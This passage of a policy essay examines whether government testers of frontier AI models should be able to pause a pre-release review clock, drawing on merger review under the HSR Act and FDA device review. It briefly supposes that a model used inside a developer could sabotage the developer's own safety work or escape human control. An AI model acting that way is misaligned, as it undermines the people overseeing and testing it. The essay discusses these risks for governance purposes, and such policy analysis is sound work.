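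A fixed clock also gives developers a reason to answer slowly. If testers ask a question on day 25 and the developer may release the model on day 30 regardless, a developer that expects the answer to cause trouble is better off sending it on day 31. It doesn't have to refuse or hide anything, since checking results carefully takes time anyway. Under the HSR Act, each day a company spends on its response delays its own merger.

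A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't reverse the release, because anyone may have kept a copy. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because it still controlled access to them. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on an OpenAI proposal of the same name, adds that the developer of a model with published weights can't observe safety incidents either, and argues that holding a developer liable after a biological attack would not undo the attack.

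This argument is weaker for the models the US government reviews now, since its framework reportedly covers only closed ones. But an attacker could still do lasting damage with a closed model before the developer cut off access.

Pausing the clock may also be milder than the alternatives. On day 30 of a fixed hold, officials with an unanswered question can allow the release or look for another power to restrict the model, as they did with export controls in June. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes that every review end in one of five ways, each with written reasons. One is "bounded delay pending additional evidence", and another is a restriction under a named legal authority. Most developers would probably prefer two more weeks and a list of questions to an order with no stated criteria for lifting it.

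The policy group ARI would allow a longer stop. Under its blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate would halt further development or deployment until the two sides resolved it. The blueprint sets no time limit on the halt, so the halt resembles the HSR wait for a response more than a pause of fixed length.

### The case against

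OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to go through an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would have to finish within a period set by statute. It could recommend changes but could not block the release. If it ran out of time because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

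A fixed date lets customers and developers plan, and it gives a testing body that can't extend its own deadline good reason to start work on the first day. OpenAI also wants to protect what it calls iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a series of versions. A hold that testers can lengthen would make each release less predictable.

Khan objects that a deadline of this kind restrains developers least when testers are busiest. If five developers submit models in the same month, CAISI may finish none of the evaluations, and the developers can release all five models anyway. Khan would replace the automatic permission with a time-limited extension, but accepts that OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to want a single government censor between a company and its customers.

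De Mooy also wants a maximum period that ends in release by default. Officials who wanted a longer restriction would have to invoke a defined legal authority and state their reasons. A short pause for evidence is compatible with this proposal if it counts towards the maximum.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposes sweeping requirements for approval before release. It argues that AI-enabled hacking calls for much better cybersecurity, not indefinite suppression of AI capabilities, and it wants CAISI to get more money to work with developers as partners. Stopping the clock with no time limit could lead to such suppression even if no official decided to ban a model. Security teams would also have to wait for a model that might help them find flaws.

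Another objection is legal. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argue that the administration lacks authority to require vetting, and they propose a voluntary route through existing agencies. Merging companies sign timing agreements knowing that the HSR Act already requires them to wait, but a developer in a voluntary scheme might have little reason to sign a contract that let testers stop the clock.

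Much of this disagreement is about delay on the government's side. OpenAI's list of constraints doesn't mention late answers from a developer, although "other constraints" might cover them. A rule could let the clock run while testers wait for their own computers, as OpenAI wants, but stop it while they wait for the developer.

### Evidence that nobody has collected yet

A second request mostly collects existing records, such as emails, business plans and sales figures, but testers may want data that the developer hasn't yet produced. For example, if they find on day 25 that a model sometimes gives dangerous advice about pathogens, they may ask how often it does so with the final safeguards switched on. To answer, the developer may have to design a test, run it and have experts grade the results.

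"Substantial compliance" is a poor standard for AI evaluations. When a company searches its files, the agency can at least ask what share of the relevant documents it produced. Experiments have no fixed total to measure against, because testers can always think of another variation worth trying. A developer could run ten tests in good faith and still be told it had not done enough.

The demand should therefore list the deliverables. For each test, it should name the model version, the tasks, the number of runs, the safeguards in place and the format of the results. A demand such as "Run these 200 tasks three times each, with and without safeguards, and send every transcript" has a clear end, unlike "Show that the model can't help an amateur make a pathogen." The developer would comply by delivering the transcripts, whatever they showed.

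A fixed list is most needed where the science is unsettled. Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, or how much AI is speeding up its own development. Testers couldn't reasonably stop the clock until a developer had proved a model safe on both points, but they could ask for a defined set of evaluation runs. If the results were unclear, they would have to decide despite the uncertainty, as merger staff often do.

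Testers may not know which test matters until they have seen the first results, so a rule that limits them to the original list could stop them following up a worrying result. They could still run the next test themselves because they have the model, whereas merger staff can't produce a company's missing emails. AI testers therefore depend somewhat less than merger staff on the cooperation of the company under review.

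### Delay caused by the testers

The companies' response usually takes up most of the wait in a merger, but the government could easily be the source of delay in an AI review. The Next Web described CAISI in 2026 as an office with fewer than 200 staff and no statutory authority. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year. He expects expert staff to be scarcer than computing power, because running tests takes far less computing than training a model. Setting up computers that can handle classified material would also take money and time.

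ARI expects that the government can keep the necessary expertise but probably cannot examine every developer continuously. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres check the government's evaluation standards, and concedes that an extra assessor adds time. It considers the delay manageable because these centres already have secure facilities and technical staff.

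So the clock should stop only for items the developer owes. Suppose the developer delivers everything on day 45, but the testers' secure computers are busy until day 60. If the clock stays stopped until then, a government budget shortage delays the release by 15 days, and the testers have less reason to fix the shortage. Khan's time-limited extension would suit this case better, particularly if a senior official had to request it and explain publicly why the testers were late.

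The rules would have to specify what counts as working access, because some cases will be borderline. For example, a developer might provide a model on time but through a connection so slow that the tests take twice as long, and each side would then blame the other for the delay.

### How long a model can wait

Second-request investigations now last an average of about nine months from the deal's announcement. A merger usually still makes sense after that long, but releasing an AI model may not, because developers now often replace models within weeks or months. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model that matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out.

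Suppose a developer expects to sell a model for six months before its successor arrives. If a hold lasts 75 days instead of 30, the developer loses 45 days of sales, about a quarter of the six months, unless it also postpones the successor. Two merging companies that close 45 days late lose some savings, but they can expect to benefit from the merger for years.

The developer may also retrain the model or add safeguards while the clock is stopped, in which case the results would describe a version that nobody will use. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. A stopped clock would need the same thresholds, because otherwise testers could treat every small fix as a reason to start again, or a developer could swap in a substantially different model on the last day.

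### What a release hold leaves out

Merging companies can't act as one until their deal closes, but a developer waiting to release a model can still use it internally, for example to write code or carry out research. ARI says there is already evidence that models used internally can reach dangerous capability thresholds before the public has any access, so its blueprint covers internal use too. Ball and Ramakrishnan think dangerous properties are likely to arise during training. They would regulate the largest developers as companies, rather than mainly regulating individual models.

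The value of stopping the clock therefore depends on what the testers are worried about. A longer hold keeps the model from customers who might use it for hacking, but it does very little to prevent the model from sabotaging the developer's own safety work, because the model is already inside the company. Testers worried about sabotage would need power over internal use, much earlier than day 25.

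### What happens when the hold ends

Merging companies can tolerate a stopped clock because they know that a complete response will start a final 30-day waiting period, after which they may close the deal unless the government acts.

An AI hold would need an equivalent end point, which the restraints of June 2026 lacked. De Mooy's default to release would provide one if it took effect as soon as the developer had answered the demand for data and the remaining days had passed.

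A right to release is safer if the government also has a way to act on what it learns. Merger agencies can ask a judge for an injunction, but under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could only publish findings and recommend changes. Anthropic (2026) proposes in its *Advanced AI Framework* that developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and bring in outside evaluators. Khan reports that the government could block or reverse deployments that failed the tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" two days before the government restricted the company's models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

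Stopping the clock helps testers more if they can block a release, because they can get better evidence before deciding whether to do so. But it could also tempt them to keep asking questions when it would be more honest to make a decision and defend it. Testers without that power gain less from stopping the clock, although a developer may still fix a serious problem once it knows about it.

### A demand on day 25

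Suppose a developer notifies a testing body on day 0, which starts a 30-day hold. On day 25 the testers demand more evaluation data. The developer finishes answering on day 45.

| Rule | Release possible | Testers' time with the complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed clock | Day 30 | None |
| Pause capped at 14 days | Day 44 | None |
| True pause | Day 50 | 5 days |
| HSR rule | Day 75 | 30 days |
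| Fixed clock that only a court can extend | Day 30, unless a court orders otherwise | Up to the court |

Under the capped pause, the clock stops on day 25 and restarts on day 39, with five days left. The developer may release the model on day 44, one day before it finishes answering. The pause delays the release by two weeks, but the testers still have to decide without the full answers.

Suppose the testers ask on day *d* and the developer takes *r* days to answer. The developer can release on day 30 under a fixed clock, day 30 + *r* under a true pause, and day *d* + *r* + 30 under the HSR rule. If the pause is capped at 14 days, the developer can release on day 30 + *r* when *r* is 14 or less, and on day 44 otherwise.

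By these formulas, a developer that takes one more day to answer under a true pause or the HSR rule releases its model one day later, so it has good reason to answer quickly. Under the capped pause, it has that reason only for the first 14 days. It can wait to answer until day 44 instead of day 39 and still release the model on the same date, but the testers then lose the five days they would have had with the results.

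The two rules also give the testers different incentives. If they had asked on day 10 and the answers had again taken 20 days, a true pause would still have ended on day 50, but the testers would have had 20 days with the answers instead of five. A true pause therefore gives the testers a reason to ask early. Under the HSR rule, they get 30 days with the answers whenever they ask, so asking on day 25 instead of day 10 doesn't reduce their time with the answers, but it delays the developer by 15 days.

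Merger staff need much of the first month to find out whether a deal raises a problem. AI testers can start testing as soon as they have access, so they have less need for a rule that protects late questions. But five days may be too short to study the results of a complicated test. One compromise would be a fresh ten-day period, the same length the HSR Act allows after the buyer's response in a cash tender offer. In the worked case, the hold would then end on day 55.

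The court rule depends on what the judge has to decide. Under ARI's proposal for emergency orders, for example, an order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force during an expedited review, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

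That standard suits an emergency but not a demand for data, because testers usually ask for data when they don't yet know whether the model is dangerous. A judge could more easily decide whether the developer had failed to supply an item on a list, much as a court decides under the HSR Act whether a company has substantially complied. The developer could release the model on day 55 if the judge gave the testers ten days after the answers arrived, or on day 30 if the judge refused.

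Testers who ask for data on day 25 would have only five days to see whether the developer was cooperating, prepare a case and get a ruling. In the Blockbuster dispute, the hearing was not due until six days after the FTC sued. The law would therefore need a short automatic extension while the judge decided, similar to ARI's. Testers could abuse that too by filing weak cases to gain a few days.

### How the FDA caps its pause

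The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stops its review clock for a medical device when it needs more information. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer notifies the FDA that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, and may not sell the device until the FDA agrees.

The FDA aims to decide 95% of these submissions within 90 "FDA days", or days when the submission is under review. Under the agency's guidance on the clock (FDA 2022), staff who need more information can settle small matters with the company while the clock runs. If getting the missing material would take too long, they send a formal request that lists every deficiency, and the clock stops that day. A complete response restarts the clock where it stopped.

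An incomplete response doesn't restart the review clock. The FDA treats the submission as having been on hold since the original request, so a company can't gain time by sending a partial response. The company has 180 calendar days from that request to respond in full. If it misses the deadline, the FDA considers the submission withdrawn, and the company has to submit again to sell the device.

The regulation gives companies 30 days, but the FDA automatically allows 180. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it allowed another 180 days. It ended that extension in 2022 to get new devices to patients sooner through shorter holds and to close abandoned files, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2022). NIH's *Additional Information Requests* (2024) still lists the limit as 180 days.

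Even 180 days can be too short. FDA Law Blog's *Mastering Responses to FDA 510(k) AI Letters* (AI here stands for "additional information") warns that a company may need new laboratory tests. The company can ask the FDA to comment on its planned answer first, but the 180 days keep running. AI developers would benefit from a similar way to get comments on a planned test, because running a test that the testers later reject as badly designed wastes everyone's time.

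The cap puts pressure on the company because it ends in withdrawal rather than permission to sell. Suppose the 14-day cap in the worked case had the same effect. The developer's notice would lapse on day 39. If the developer gave notice again on day 45, with its answers complete, a new 30-day hold would end on day 75, the same date as under the HSR rule. If it had answered by day 39, it could have released the model on day 44, so missing the cap by six days would delay the release by 31 days.

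A penalty that steep is fair only if the developer can finish the work in time. The FDA's limit is long enough for many new tests. But under a 14-day cap, testers could make a developer miss the deadline by requesting an experiment that takes a month. Either the cap would have to depend on what the testers request, or the developer would need a quick way to show that an item couldn't be completed in time.

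According to FDA figures, by 30 June 2026 the agency had decided 3,377 of the submissions it received in fiscal 2025. These decisions took an average of 76 days with the FDA and 66 days waiting for the company. At least 60% of the decided submissions spent some time on hold, and a fifth spent about 150 days or more on hold. The FDA withdrew another 157 submissions, about 4% of those it had accepted for review.

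Antitrust agencies issue second requests in only about 2% of eligible mergers, but testers who review only the most capable AI models will probably request more data at a rate closer to the FDA's. A rule written for rare cases could then apply to most of the important releases, and developers would have to plan for the later release date every time.

The FDA also checks that a submission is complete before starting its substantive review. The share that failed this check fell from 20.5% in fiscal 2023 to 7.2% in fiscal 2025. An electronic form that shows a company when it has filled in every required section may have helped. But the average time on hold was 66 days in both years. A testing body should publish a list of what it needs on day 0, but shouldn't expect it to prevent most later questions.

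The FDA aims to tell each company within 60 FDA days whether it needs more information. For about 40% of fiscal 2025 submissions, it sent this first substantive message between day 57 and day 60. It also made about 40% of its decisions between day 85 and day 90. Staff given 30 days to test an AI model would probably do the same, sending many of their demands in the last week. If demands were due two-thirds of the way through, as at the FDA, the deadline would be day 20.

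The FDA example has two limits. First, the 180-day cap applies to each request, not to the whole review. The longest total hold for a 2025 submission was 362 days, so the FDA can apparently stop the clock more than once. Second, the cap restrains the company much more than the agency. If the FDA has not decided after 100 FDA days, it must give the company an explanation and an estimated date, but the company still can't sell the device.

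Even so, the FDA meets its own goal in about 98% of cases. Companies pay fees that help fund the reviews, and the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry. The current agreement covers submissions received up to September 2027. A draft of the next agreement keeps the 90-day goal and emphasises early communication so that fewer submissions go on hold, according to Holland & Knight (2026). It was still a proposal in summer 2026, when the FDA scheduled a public meeting on it (Federal Register, 2026). A testing body funded by similar fees might have less need to stop the clock for its own delays.

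### How each side could abuse the rules

| Rule | What a developer could do | What testers could do | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed clock | Answer after the release date | Ask for too much and report that the developer failed to answer | Fines for missing a listed item |
| True pause | Send partial answers and argue that they are complete | Ask for more than they need, or ask repeatedly | One itemised demand |
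| Capped pause | Wait until the cap has passed | Use the full pause in every review | The notice lapses if answers are late |
| HSR rule | Declare its answers complete too early | Ask on the last day, or reject answers on small points | Early deadlines for demands and deficiency notices |
| Court extension | Run out the clock before a judge can rule | Bring weak cases to gain days | A short automatic extension and a narrow legal question |

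Allowing only one demand that stops the clock would prevent testers from extending a hold repeatedly. But merger staff, who also get only one, respond by asking for everything. Testers could instead have a fixed number of paused days for the whole review and divide them among several demands, which would give them some reason to keep the first one short. They could still ask further questions without stopping the clock.

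A senior official should approve and sign each demand. The official would have to be outside the team that wants the data but close enough to the work to judge whether the data matters. No single office is in charge under the government's present framework, so it isn't clear who would do this. The demand should explain, for each item, what the testers found and how the answer could change their decision, and a request whose answer couldn't change the decision shouldn't stop the clock.

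Testers should also have a deadline for saying that an answer is incomplete. In the Blockbuster case, FTC staff took almost three weeks to report that they couldn't open a file properly. Two business days should be enough to check whether an AI developer has sent every listed run in a readable form. If the testers reported no problem by then, the clock would restart. They could reject an answer because results were missing or corrupted, but not because the results were worrying. A worrying result is a reason to act on the model, but it doesn't make the answer incomplete.

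A developer that thinks a demand is excessive needs a fast appeal. The FTC's internal appeal, which can take ten business days, would be too slow. For AI, three business days and a few pages from each side might be realistic. De Mooy wants developers to be able to appeal to a different government authority, which would address the complaint that merger agencies judge their own demands.

The rule must also specify whether the clock runs during an appeal. If the clock stays stopped regardless of the result, a developer loses time by appealing even when it is right. If the clock keeps running, every developer has a reason to appeal. The testing body could stop the clock during the appeal, then count those days toward the hold if the developer wins. In the worked case, a developer that appealed on day 25 and won on day 30 could release its model that day.

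Testers could also name the two or three most important items, have the developer answer those first, and promise to say by a fixed date whether they still need the rest. The DOJ's fast track of 2026 works similarly. Suppose the developer answers the priority items on day 32 and the testers drop the others on day 35. Under a true pause, five days remain, so release is possible on day 40 instead of day 50. If the testers still want everything, the developer loses no time as long as it has kept working on the rest.

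Any published limit on a pause could become its normal length. A 14-day cap might lengthen short pauses if testers who need four days take 14 because the rules allow it, even though the FTC's limit of 35 custodians may have shortened custodian lists. De Mooy proposes publishing annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and in some cases a log of extensions. If the figures also separated the days spent waiting for developers from the days spent waiting for testers, as the FDA's do, outsiders could see whether the pauses were longer than the missing data required.
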